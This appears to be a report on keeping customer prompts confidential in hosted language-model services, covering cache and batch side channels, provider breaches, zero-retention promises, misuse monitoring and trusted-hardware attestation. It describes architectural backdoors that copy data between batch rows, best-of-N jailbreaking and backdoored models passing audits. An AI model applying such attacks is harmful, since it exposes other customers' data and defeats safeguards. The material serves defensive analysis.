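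Rounding has a milder effect. Chips may add the same numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, and the tiny rounding differences occasionally change a word in the output. Firm B could in theory use this to learn something about how busy the service is, though it would learn more from the delay.

An attacker can alter a model so that it moves data between rows of a batch. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler et al., 2025) shows how to do this by adding steps to the architecture, the sequence of calculations that uses the model's weights. The added steps copy information from one row to another. An attacker whose request shares the batch can then read other users' inputs and outputs, or control what the model tells them. The attacker must first get the altered architecture into service, for instance by publishing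 a model that a provider adopts. Retraining the weights would not reliably remove the backdoor, because it is in the architecture.

Küchler and colleagues also built a defence that applies noninterference directly. Their program traces every path through the calculation to prove that no row can affect another. It checks the model before deployment, so it need not slow any request. It found over 200 models on the public library Hugging Face that accidentally leaked between rows. These models used one rounding scale for the whole batch, so a large number in one request made rounding coarser for all the others.

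### Break-ins at hosting platforms

An attacker may not need any of this if the platform around the model has an ordinary security hole. In 2024 the cloud security company Wiz described one at Replicate, which runs models that customers upload as software packages. Wiz's researchers uploaded a malicious package that let them run commands inside Replicate's systems. From there they reached a queue of other customers' requests, which would have let them read or alter prompts and results. Replicate fixed the hole after Wiz reported it. A service that runs only its own models avoids this way in, because customers send it only text.

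The company Phala runs models inside trusted execution environments (TEEs), hardware meant to isolate a program even from the machine's operator. According to Kang, Phala disclosed in November 2026 that an attacker could read inference requests even though the hardware worked as designed.

### Defences and what they cost

**Separate caches.** If each customer has its own cache, Firm B's requests cannot match Firm A's. Estimates of the added delay and expense differ widely. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) measured a wait for the first word that was 2.3–8.9% longer with a 13-billion-weight model and 8.3–38.9% longer with a 70-billion-weight one. Sun and colleagues calculated that full separation would multiply the price of input by 2.29 to 3.14. Gu and colleagues expected separate caches to keep many of the benefits of caching, but according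 to *CachePrune* (2026), they lose most of them.

Much of the disagreement depends on how often a customer repeats its own text. In Sun and colleagues' price model, reading a token from the cache costs 0.1 of the normal rate and storing it costs 1.25. If every customer of a coding tool sends the same 5,000 tokens of instructions, a shared cache reduces their cost to the equivalent of 500 tokens per request. With separate caches, the instructions in a customer's first request cost the equivalent of 6,250 tokens, 12.5 times as much. But if the customer sends 100 requests before the stored text expires, the total for the instructions is only 11.5% higher than with a shared cache. Peng and colleagues' developer already had a separate cache, because Anthropic does not share caches between organisations, and almost all of the developer's input still came from it. A builder that works on one bid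 all week would also lose little from having a separate cache.

Sun and colleagues suggest a compromise that adds 1.7–2.5% to the modelled cost. The operator shares only approved public openings, such as a coding tool's instructions, and separates everything after them. The list of approved openings has to be strict, because tender documents are public too and Firm B wants to know whether somebody has loaded them. A system that sorts text by looking for personal details, such as phone and card numbers, might well allow a tunnel tender to be shared.

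Gu and colleagues point out that a provider can keep a shared cache and delay every matched reply until it takes as long as an unmatched one. The cache still saves computation, but customers lose the speed. The provider also has to hide the number of cached tokens and the discount for them.

Anyone who can watch the network can also learn about an answer from the lengths of its tokens. Services often send an answer one token at a time, and encryption hides the letters in each token but not how many there are. *From Models to Services* (2026) recounts that Weiss and colleagues trained a model on these lengths, reconstructed 29% of commercial assistants' responses and identified the topic of 55%. Padding every token to the same size hides the lengths but uses some extra data. The number of tokens and the time between them remain visible, and hiding those slows the service down. If a service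 sends 50 tokens a second and makes every answer look 1,000 tokens long, a 200-token reply takes 20 seconds instead of four.

If chips are reserved for Firm A, it no longer shares a cache, batches or a queue for the chip with other customers. Peng and colleagues' figures for reserved hardware showed that this is the most expensive option for a firm with light traffic. Reserved chips would not have helped at Replicate, where the exposed queue sat outside the machines that ran the models, and they do not prevent leaks through packet lengths.

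**Clearing memory.** Leftover KV caches are worth erasing, since *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) finds that an attacker who obtains one can reconstruct the user's input from it. Overwriting the 1.34 GB cache of a 4,096-token request takes only about 0.4 milliseconds on a chip that writes 3.35 TB a second. Erasing after every request adds more work than the overwriting itself, because the model then has to process the whole conversation again for each follow-up question. A provider can avoid most of this extra work by keeping cache blocks for the same customer and clearing them only before another customer receives them.

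Firm A still has to trust that the clearing works every time, even though the software has had at least 37 faults in this area. Kang's team has proved for one small service that a successful response depends only on the current request and the approved model, not on anything earlier requests left in memory. That service runs Qwen3-0.6B, which has less than 1% as many weights as the 70-billion-weight model in these examples.

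## Promises not to keep or use customer data

Clearing a chip's memory does not remove copies that the provider makes deliberately. Premise 4 requires the provider to keep no copies, and most customers have only a contract to assure them of this. A provider that promises not to train on customer data can still store it for years and let its staff read it. Firm A might read that promise in its contract and wrongly conclude that a draft bid disappears once the model has answered. Customers can easily confuse four different promises.

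| Promise | What the provider can still do |
| --- | --- |
| Not to train on the data | Store the draft, let staff read it, lose it to a thief |
| Not to store the data | Scan the draft as it arrives and keep notes about it |
| Not to let staff read the data | Store the draft, and let software or another company read it |
| Not to use anything derived from the data | Keep the draft as an untouched backup |

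Derived data, such as a topic label, a risk score or a list of the links in a document, can be sensitive even when it contains none of the original text. For example, a burst of requests just before a deadline may reveal that Firm A is bidding.

The promise not to store data is the strongest of these, because nobody can later read, steal or train on data that no longer exists. Customers sometimes have to ask for it separately. On the relay service OpenRouter, turning off training in the account settings excludes companies that train on prompts but not companies that store them, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), an article from the news site anoni.net. Avoiding storage requires changing other settings.

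A provider may also keep some data after a user deletes it. On its consumer plans, Anthropic removes a deleted conversation from its storage systems within 30 days, but if the user has allowed training, it may keep a de-identified version in its training pipelines for up to five years. These terms would apply if an estimator at Firm A pasted a draft into a personal account, whatever Firm A had negotiated for its business account.

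### What zero data retention covers

Zero data retention (ZDR) is a provider's promise not to store prompts and answers after it has served a request. The promise usually has exceptions, the simplest of which cover features that can't work without storage. Fireworks AI, which hosts open-weight models for other companies, offers an account-wide ZDR setting that is off by default. Turning it on blocks file uploads and batch jobs (large sets of requests that the service works through later) that require storage. EconoTimes' *Fireworks’ Enterprise ZDR Setting Leaves Existing Batch Files in Place* (2026) reports that the setting does not erase batch files uploaded earlier, so the customer has to delete them.

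A ZDR promise may also cover only one of the companies that handle the data. Notion, which sells software for shared notes and documents, promises ZDR to its enterprise customers. KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026) reports that, according to Notion, the promise covers requests to the companies that run the models. It does not cover chat history or a usage-analysis feature called Insights, for which Notion itself has to store conversations.

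A stored KV cache is a less obvious case because it keeps the customer's text in numerical form after the request ends. A ZDR contract should state whether this counts as storage and how soon the provider erases the cache.

A provider may still check text sent under ZDR. Some customers can use ZDR with Anthropic's newest models, but Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that this changes only the storage and later review of their data. The company's automatic filters still check every request as it arrives, and its usage policy still applies.

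### Anthropic's 30-day rule

In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which it considered much more capable than their predecessors and more dangerous if misused. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, mainly against cyberattacks and biological misuse, and Mythos is available only to approved partners. From 9 June, Anthropic kept every prompt and answer from both models for 30 days. This rule applied on every platform that offered the models, including the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

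Consumers and most businesses saw no change, since Anthropic already stored their data. The rule affected customers who had negotiated ZDR. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, from the research firm Forrester, described the rule as overriding existing zero-retention agreements. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets slightly narrower terms. A customer with ZDR keeps it for older models but has to turn on retention in any workspace that uses the new ones. On Microsoft's cloud, the customer has to create a separate subscription for the new models.

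A firm that did nothing therefore remained covered by the old promise not to retain its data, but lost access to the best models. If Firm B lets the provider retain its data and Firm A does not, Firm A has to prepare its bids with a weaker model than Firm B uses.

AWS's *Data retention* lists Fable 5 as unavailable in the default mode and allowed only in "provider_data_share" mode. Anthropic states that data retained in this mode stays in AWS. Firm A would also want to know who may examine that data.

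Anthropic withdrew the promise not to store data but kept or added others. In its June announcement, it said it would not use the retained data to train new Claude models or for any purpose unrelated to safety. By default, its staff cannot read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read one if, for example, an automated system flags it for potential harm, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. The system deletes the data after 30 days unless a safety system has flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

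In a forum thread about the announcement, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, one user objected that the promise to delete data applied only "in almost all cases". The user read this phrase as permission to keep data for as long as the company wanted. The exceptions Anthropic has since listed are narrower than that, but the user was right that 30 days is a minimum. *Covered Models* now gives the period as "at least 30 days".

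Thirty days is also long compared with the time needed to prepare a bid. If Firm A works on its tunnel bid for three weeks, the provider's store will hold every version on the night the firm submits it, including the prices Firm A considered and rejected. Someone who broke in that night would learn how low the firm had been prepared to go.

Many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which measures AI reasoning with secret puzzles, also did not run its verified tests on the model, because Anthropic would have stored the questions. In an August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that the retention rule would be unpopular with customers used to zero retention.

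In early September Anthropic announced an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets customers hold the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that more than 100 customers, including large banks, helped design it, and that it will roll out in phases from the autumn. Until EFS is ready, eligible customers can use ZDR with Fable.

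CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* makes the change sound larger than it was. According to Anthropic's pages, the 30-day retention minimum is still the default, and it also applies to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which the company added to the list on 9 November. The zero data retention (ZDR) option is temporary, and Anthropic may change or withdraw it. It covers only the Fable models, in a customer's own internal applications. It is meant for organisations whose privacy or regulatory obligations make storage by Anthropic difficult, which a bank can probably show more easily than a builder can.

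### The safety case for keeping requests

Anthropic justifies retention by arguing that some attacks can't be detected from any single request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. If each variation has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also consist of many small tasks that each look harmless. When a thief uses a firm's stolen login, the main sign may be a change in how the account is used.

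Suppose a filter finds 1% of an honest customer's requests suspicious and 10% of an attacker's. One suspicious request is weak evidence, because honest customers are so much more numerous that they send most of the suspicious requests too. Over 200 requests, the honest customer averages two suspicious ones and the attacker 20. If the provider investigates anyone who reaches ten, it catches the attacker more than 99% of the time and bothers about one honest customer in 25,000. (This treats requests as independent, which real ones are not, so the actual figures would be worse.)

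In this example, however, the provider needs only a running count. It could score each request on arrival, discard the text and keep the score. That would work against an attack the filter already recognises, such as repeated variations of one prompt. But the provider could not reread last week's requests after discovering a new kind of attack, and scores alone would not show that two accounts are each doing half of the same job. The provider could save more detailed notes on each request, but the more detail they contain, the more they need the same protection as the text. So the case for keeping full text is stronger for unfamiliar attacks and attacks spread across accounts than for the best-of-N example.

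According to Anthropic, the customers it consulted generally accepted the safety argument, but retention still caused problems for many of them. If a firm lets another company store its data, it may have to notify all its own customers and amend their contracts. Some firms also work under rules that limit who may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents or reports on drug safety, and Anthropic's reviewers are not among those allowed. Forrester also complained that Anthropic alone decides what its safeguards detect and how sensitive they are, without any real public governance.

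If a provider gave trusted customers, such as an established construction firm, a blanket exemption from monitoring, their logins would become more valuable to criminals. Anthropic reports that some of the misuse it has seen involved credentials stolen from enterprise customers.

### Monitoring without the provider's own copy

With EFS, Firm A can store its activity data in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys, and keep the log of who opens the data. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and sends any warning directly to Firm A, whose own staff investigate. Customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. Anthropic does not charge for the service, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing and moving the data.

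This deals with several of the customers' objections. Someone who broke into Anthropic's storage would not find a month of Firm A's bids there. Firm A's staff would do the reviewing, and no new company would hold its records. But Anthropic's detection software still has to read the text, so Firm A has to trust that the software sends out only warnings.

Attacks that span several customers are harder to handle this way. If somebody splits an attack between accounts at two firms, the software has to compare information from both firms' stores, and whatever it extracts for the comparison is derived data. Anthropic had published few technical details when it announced EFS, so it was unclear how much data would leave each store.

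Sending warnings to the customer works well when a thief is using Firm A's login, because Firm A wants to stop the thief. If Firm A's own management is behind the misuse, warnings work badly and Anthropic would have to rely on its real-time filters. Restricting the service to eligible firms makes misuse by management less likely.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced its own approach, Private Safety Processing, a way to monitor for misuse without retaining customers' prompts and outputs. It supports ZDR for the company's most capable models. OpenAI promised a technical paper for September. The design raises the same question about derived data, since any system that connects a customer's requests over several days has to keep some information about the earlier ones.

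Ordinary ZDR is still better than either arrangement for a firm concerned mainly with confidentiality, if the provider honours it, because the firm has to take less on trust. Customer-held storage is clearly better than storage by the provider. Hardware that can prove which monitoring software is running may eventually reduce the trust that is still needed.

### When a court orders a provider to keep data

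A court order may also force a provider to break its promise to delete data. In May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers. The order covered conversations that users had deleted themselves, and most of those users had nothing to do with the case. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds but had to keep saving new conversations until that autumn.

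OpenAI said the order did not cover business customers with ZDR because the company had no logs of theirs to preserve. A court can't obtain a draft that no longer exists, though it might order a provider to start saving new ones. Under a 30-day rule, the provider always holds a month of data that a court could order it to keep. Anthropic's terms allow for this with an exception for data it is legally required to keep, as any company's terms would have to.

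### Two million baited prompts

A customer normally cannot see whether a provider keeps its promises, but the security company Dragos found a way to catch some of the failures. From July to November 2026, its researchers sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained secrets that existed nowhere else, planted as bait and known as canary tokens. These included web links and working keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud. If anybody used a key, Dragos knew that somebody had read the prompt it came from.

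Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, announced on 19 November that attackers had broken into at least three companies that run models for others. None of the three knew until Dragos told them. The earliest break-in happened in mid-July. Dragos did not name the companies.

In the largest of the three break-ins, the attackers copied every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. Within hours, they tried some of the keys in those requests, searched the accounts for more credentials and tried to add users of their own. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports that they took a couple of hundred Amazon keys, which were used in tens of thousands of automated calls to Amazon's systems. According to KIberblick's *Dragos* (2026), an article on a German technology site, the stolen requests included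 some that the provider had rejected before any model ran. The attackers must therefore have been reading traffic as it entered the service, so deleting requests after serving them would not have prevented the theft. In the other two break-ins, some of the stolen requests were marked for zero data retention (ZDR).

Other leaks did not require a break-in. On one marketplace, requests go to whichever seller offers the lowest price. Some sellers offered models cheaply, then logged and read the requests they received. Dragos watched people on home internet connections open the secret links in a browser and try the passwords by hand. A separate relay sent part of its traffic to this marketplace without telling its customers.

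Dragos also found that a Chinese AI laboratory's systems opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked ZDR or "no data collection". This happened even when requests went through American companies that resold the models. One link appeared in a company chat 24 days after the request, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. A large American provider opened another link more than two months after a single request to its search service.

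These results are a lower bound on how many prompts outsiders read. Let s be the share of prompts that somebody other than the customer reads, and q the chance that a reader uses the bait. The share that Dragos can detect is

d = s × q,

which can never be larger than s. Suppose the bait in one prompt out of 1,000 gets used. If every reader tries every key, readers saw one prompt in 1,000. If they try only a tenth of the keys, they saw one in 100. Dragos can measure d but not q, so the true share could be much higher than the detected one.

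For a firm like Firm A, q may be close to zero. A thief looking for a tunnel price has no reason to try an Amazon key, and a careful one would avoid it in case it was bait. To catch such a thief, Firm A would need bait that appeals to a builder, such as an invented subcontractor with a suspiciously low quote and a working phone number. Even if nobody called the number, someone might still have read the draft.

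The lower bound applies to reading, which is not always criminal. An attempt to exploit an Amazon key is good evidence of theft, but automatic software may open a link to check whether it is dangerous. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, offered an explanation of this kind.

### What the companies disclosed

On 22 November OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers from its service and withdrawn zero data retention (ZDR) status from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's connection to one model. Researchers had flagged some of these providers, and OpenRouter removed other endpoints as a precaution. It found no breach of its own systems. KIberblick notes that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has said whether the three removed providers are the three that attackers broke into.

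OpenRouter now plans to run similar bait tests continuously and to check whether providers forward requests to third parties. It will require "appropriate assurances and validation" before it restores ZDR status to an endpoint. Previously, much of the ZDR label's value depended on what providers reported about themselves.

The notice links to statements from companies that had incidents of their own. At Together AI, an AI coding agent accidentally published an access token, and somebody used it to download stored samples of customers' prompts and search them for credentials. Together has since made zero data retention (ZDR) the default for new accounts. A routing fault at Novita sent some requests for MiniMax's models to MiniMax itself, where outsiders may have read or stored them. Both incidents put customers' text somewhere they would not have expected, and neither began with an attack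 on a model.

*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* summarises the explanation MiniMax published on 24 November. MiniMax's security monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. OpenRouter's report had identified some of these requests as zero data retention (ZDR). MiniMax switched the mechanism off on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the recorded links. Apart from the opened links, it found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached third parties.

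This is a plain case of a provider using derived data. MiniMax may not have kept any complete prompt, but a private link can be as confidential as the text around it, particularly if anyone with the link can open the document. A builder that shares drawings through such links would have exposed the drawings.

Dragos's account of MiniMax is more serious. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Dragos named MiniMax as a company whose systems exposed users' confidential data even when the users had opted out of storage. Moore, Dragos's chief research officer, said that unidentified parties had accessed the data. If MiniMax is the unnamed laboratory in Dragos's write-up, an automatic link scanner would not by itself explain why the link appeared in the company chat, though security staff might have pasted it there to discuss it. Atlas Cloud,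 which resells MiniMax's models, told customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of those models as exposed.

A zero-data-retention (ZDR) mark binds only the company that receives the request. If that company forwards the text, the next one may have made no such promise, and every company in the chain can read all of it. Dragos considers that buying directly from the company that runs the model leaves the least exposure, short of running it in-house, but a breach at that company would still expose the data.

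Notion used Fireworks to sort users' conversations for its Insights feature. Fireworks had promised by contract to keep no data, but the promise failed. Fireworks suffered two break-ins in October 2026. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that in the second, on 24 October, intruders reached Fireworks' development machines by attacking a cloud company that hosted them.

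Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) shows how little a customer can do once intruders have breached its provider. Fireworks first told Notion on 2 November that intruders had taken a small dataset, which turned out to contain only artificial test data. Notion disconnected its systems the next morning and deleted everything it had at Fireworks on 4 November, eleven days after the intruders had reached the development machines. On 6 November Fireworks warned that the intruders might also have taken customer data. Two days later it confirmed what that data was, and Notion found real conversations in it.

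Notion says that under 1% of workspaces were affected. It describes the exposed chats as "unattributable", meaning that they carried no label showing who wrote them or which company they came from, though its later advisory limits this to the vast majority of affected workspaces. Removing labels protects a question about spreadsheet formulas well enough, but a draft bid can still reveal its source because it usually names the bidder, the client and the project in its first paragraph.

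While investigating the theft of the conversations, Notion discovered that Fireworks had kept them. Notion wrote that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used". Fireworks said in an update that its service for running models keeps no data by default and that the incident did not affect that service. Both statements could be true if Notion's sorting ran as batch jobs, which need stored files, but that is only a guess.

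## Hardware that proves what software is running

Premise 4 is that the provider runs the software it describes and keeps no copy of customer data. The failures of zero data retention in 2026 gave customers good reason to want more than a contractual promise of this. Some processors can supply technical evidence. They run a program inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a region of memory that the hardware encrypts and closes to everything else on the machine, including the operating system. The processor also signs a statement of which program it loaded there, which is called attestation. Engineers call serving a language model this way confidential inference.

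Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that an attacker already controls the host machine, the network and the storage, and that only the TEE remains safe. They also count the provider's employees as possible attackers, so Firm A would no longer have to trust each employee with its draft.

### From start-up to encrypted prompt

Suppose Firm A wants to send its tunnel bid to a model inside a TEE. The exchange has five steps.

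1. The machine starts the TEE and loads the serving software. The hardware computes a hash of each component, a short fingerprint that changes completely if one character of the component changes.
2. The software inside the TEE generates a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but decrypting it takes the private key, which stays inside.
3. Firm A's computer sends a fresh random number, called a nonce.
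4. The processor signs the hash, the nonce and the public key with a secret signing key that its manufacturer has certified.
5. Firm A's computer checks the signature, the nonce and the hash. Only if all three are right does it encrypt the draft with the TEE's public key and send it.

One hash can cover the whole stack of software. Start with h₀ = 0, and for each component cᵢ, in the order of loading, compute

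hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ cᵢ),

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. The last value, h, changes if anybody alters, adds or reorders a component. The processor then produces the signature

σ = Sign(sk; h ‖ r ‖ pk),

where sk is its secret signing key, r the nonce and pk the TEE's public key. Firm A accepts the machine if

Verify(vk; h ‖ r ‖ pk, σ) = true, r is the number it just sent, and h is on its list of approved versions,

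where vk is the public key for checking that processor's signatures.

Each part prevents a different fraud. Without the signature, the provider could invent a hash. Without the nonce, it could replay an old statement from an honest machine. Without the list, it could run a program that saves every draft and truthfully report that program's hash. If the signature did not cover the public key, the provider could attach its own key to a genuine statement.

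According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), passing these checks is evidence that the machine launched the approved software in a genuine TEE. This evidence is only as reliable as the TEE, the list and the manufacturer's signing system. It also covers only the launch, so h stays the same if an attacker later exploits a bug and runs new code inside the TEE.

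Confidentiality also depends on where the request is decrypted. In one arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the provider decrypts each request outside the TEE and then forwards the plain text to it. This can protect the model's weights from theft, but it exposes Firm A's draft bid to the provider. Firm A needs the other arrangement, in which its own computer encrypts the draft and only the TEE can decrypt it.

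### Bringing in the GPU

The first TEEs protected only a computer's main processor (the CPU), but language models run mostly on GPUs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to extend the protection. With a GPU that has its own TEE, such as NVIDIA's H100, data travels to the GPU encrypted. The GPU decrypts it only in its private memory, switches off its debugging functions and signs its own attestation. Alternatively, the provider can attach an ordinary GPU to the CPU's TEE and block other programs from using it. The data then crosses between the two chips unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this "is not airtight".

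A GPU with its own TEE gives Firm A a second attestation to check. Fortanix, a security company, explains that an NVIDIA service compares the GPU's firmware, drivers and settings with known good values and returns a signed token. Software then combines the token with the CPU's attestation and must establish that the two chips are working together. Otherwise, a provider could present a genuine attestation from an idle GPU while an unprotected GPU processed the draft. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source prototype, combines the checks for an Intel CPU and an H100.

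Large models need several GPUs, and the links between them also carry confidential data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left those links out of their 2025 design, and *Attestable Audits* (2025) listed the lack of multi-GPU support as a limit of the technology at the time. Support has improved since. In *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026), a Cohere director says that data now stays protected "across CPU and GPU interconnects".

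### Products in use and on trial

Apple, Google and Meta all run confidential systems in production, according to the essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference*. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for an Apple device to process itself. Apple publishes every production version of the software in a public log, and a device sends data only to machines whose attested software appears there. To run a version that saved prompts, Apple would have to publish it where outside researchers could find it. But Apple built the system for features of its own devices, and a construction firm needs a model it can rent.

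On 16 September 2026, Cohere added confidential computing to Model Vault, its service for businesses, at no extra charge over the standard version. Cohere says that every answer comes with an attestation report. Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens for each request or only when the machine starts. A check for each request would let Firm A refuse to send a particular draft to a machine that had not passed, whereas a check only at start-up would leave it relying on the provider to choose a machine that had.

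Model Vault also gives each customer a dedicated deployment, so Firm A and Firm B would not share chips. This prevents leaks through shared caches and batches, but a firm with light traffic again pays for idle hardware. Cohere says the encryption costs nothing extra compared with the standard version, which was already dedicated.

OpenAI's Private Inference is at an earlier stage. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that OpenAI presented the idea on 29 September and began a pilot with a small group of business customers on 25 November. OpenAI has not set a date for general release. Its product page lists the service as alpha, with no price yet, according to *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网. If OpenAI extends the service to its best models, Firm A would no longer have to choose between strong confidentiality and the strongest model, which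 was the difficulty with Anthropic's 30-day rule.

OpenAI pairs the service with Private Safety Processing, its method of looking for misuse without storing prompts. In the OpenAI talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues that attestation and encryption can support strong safeguards. A TEE could confine a filter so that it outputs only "flagged" or "not flagged", and Firm A, or an auditor it trusts, could read the attested code to confirm this. But publishing the whole filter would also help attackers get around it. The provider could instead publish the code that controls what leaves the TEE and keep the detection rules secret. Even so, *private ai clouds* counts abuse monitoring among the things users of these systems still have to trust.

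### The cost of doing without trusted hardware

TEEs slow a model down only slightly. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, measured an overhead below 7% for most typical requests and close to zero for larger models and longer texts. Most of the overhead came from moving data between the CPU and the GPU. For a model with 8 billion weights, the checks and encryption in *OpenPcc* add time equal to a single-digit percentage of the GPU's processing time, on top of the hardware's overhead.

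A customer who uses a TEE has to trust the chip's maker. Fully encrypted computation avoids this because the provider's machines never hold the plain text. In homomorphic encryption, the provider calculates directly on encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted answer that only Firm A can read. The method takes a lot of computation because each encrypted number is much larger than the original. Every operation also adds a little random noise, which the server must periodically remove before it corrupts the result.

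A second method, secret sharing, divides the data between servers that different companies run. Suppose the draft contains the number 20 and the model has to multiply it by a weight of 3. Firm A's computer splits 20 into 57 and −37 and sends one part to each of two servers. They calculate 171 and −111, and Firm A adds the results to get 60. Neither server has seen the 20. (Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed size, so that a single part reveals nothing about the total.)

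Multiplying a secret number by a known weight is easy, but a model also has to multiply secret numbers by each other and find the larger of two secret numbers. These operations require the servers to exchange messages in every layer, for every token. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) took about five minutes to produce one token from a model with 7 billion weights, using three servers. At that speed, a 200-token reply takes about 17 hours. An H100 reads the 14 GB of weights in a model that size in about 4 milliseconds, so its theoretical minimum for the same reply is under a second.

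The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, since *PUMA* ran on ordinary processors and later protocols are faster, but the gap is still far too wide for a firm that checks long contracts all day. Secret sharing also replaces trust in a chip maker with trust that the companies running the servers will not combine their parts. TEEs are the practical option for a buyer in 2026 who wants a large model and technical protection from the people who host it.

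### What a valid attestation leaves open

Attestation identifies a program, but Firm A still has to find out what that program does. Kang points out that an approved application could return the correct answer while logging the prompt to the unprotected part of the machine. Every check in step 5 would still pass, because the application's hash would match the approved one.

Somebody therefore has to read the source code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend opening it to everyone whose data is at stake. But the machine runs a compiled file, and whoever compiles it can add something that is not in the source. The best remedy Pattern Labs and Anthropic offer is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same file. Firm A's auditor can then build the program independently and compare hashes. This works only if every stage of the build is reproducible,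 including the packaging of the libraries that come with the program.

Firm A also has to keep its list of approved versions up to date. Providers change their serving software often, and each change produces a new hash. When somebody finds a security hole in an old version, Firm A must remove that version from the list. Otherwise an attacker could run the faulty version and still pass every check.

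A provider can publish a hash of a model's weights without revealing them, and Firm A can then confirm that it gets the same model every day. The hash does not show that the weights are sound, because a model with a backdoor also has a valid hash. *Attestable Audits* proposes a partial solution, in which the provider and an auditor load the model, the test program and the test data into a TEE, which runs the tests and publishes a signed result. Firm A can then check that the model it uses is the one that passed. But a test covers only the situations its designers included, so a model sabotaged to misprice one kind of tunnel would probably pass a general safety test.

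Checks on what software is running can be incomplete. Kang's research group audited six TEE-based inference systems in *Attested Code, Unattested Behavior* and found nine recurring classes of failure. In some cases, verification succeeded even though the model was not the one the user had approved. In others, verification did not cover the settings that control how the model generates text, or did not show that the CPU and GPU had taken part in the same calculation. A provider could exploit the first kind of failure to replace an expensive model with a cheap one, which would give Firm A worse estimates without exposing its secrets.

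A TEE separates what is inside it from what is outside, but it does not separate two firms' requests running inside the same TEE. Those requests can still share a cache, a queue and a batch, so Premises 2 and 3 depend on the serving software, as they do on an ordinary machine. Attestation helps indirectly, because Firm A can insist on a version of that software that keeps each customer's cache separate.

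### Two break-ins in November 2026

Two companies that sell confidential inference, Phala and NEAR AI, reported serious break-ins within weeks of each other. The TEE hardware apparently worked in both cases.

Miller (2026) explains in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that the Phala server attackers breached was running in a developer bypass mode, which lets programmers test software without the full protection. The attackers also had to get through the systems around the TEE, which they did through Phala's monitoring dashboard. Miller thinks a properly used TEE should have stopped the theft.

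Warning signs were public by May 2026, when *Is private inference real yet?*, a review of several providers, found that every one of Phala's own models started from a developer version of the software. That version let the operator log in to the machine. The login was part of the software that the hardware measured, so attestation recorded it accurately, and a customer's computer could only respond by refusing to send data. The review does not show that the same login played a part in November, but it would have given a careful buyer enough reason to stay away.

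Phala lost its OpenRouter traffic because of the break-in. OpenRouter had sent it 40 to 75 billion tokens a day but stopped after 11 November. Miller reports that Phala was apparently one of three providers OpenRouter removed. By Miller's estimate, TEE specialists carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, so even one removal in three is more than their share of traffic would predict. Three companies are too few to show that TEE specialists are less safe than other providers, but they do show that a buyer can't treat the TEE label as a guarantee.

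NEAR AI's attacker got inside the TEE. SGLang, the open-source serving program, has an administrative function for loading new weights that can execute incoming data as code. Operators are supposed to set a password for this function, but NEAR AI had not. The function was protected from the internet only by a separate proxy that screened incoming requests. Miller found that a flaw in the proxy let an outside request through between 6 and 8 November.

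In its *Security Incident Report* (2026), NEAR AI acknowledges that on 8 November the attacker could have observed requests on the server, including those in confidential mode. From there the attacker reached other systems and downloaded account details for about 100 users, along with chat histories and settings from 18 AI agents running outside any TEE. Firm A's check would have passed throughout, because the machine had launched the approved software, which itself contained the vulnerability.

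Outside reviewers had come close to finding the vulnerability. The company teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI's service, reviewed dozens of versions of the provider's software. It noted in August that the administrative functions had no password, and in September that only the proxy protected them, but it missed the function that could run code and the flaw in the proxy.

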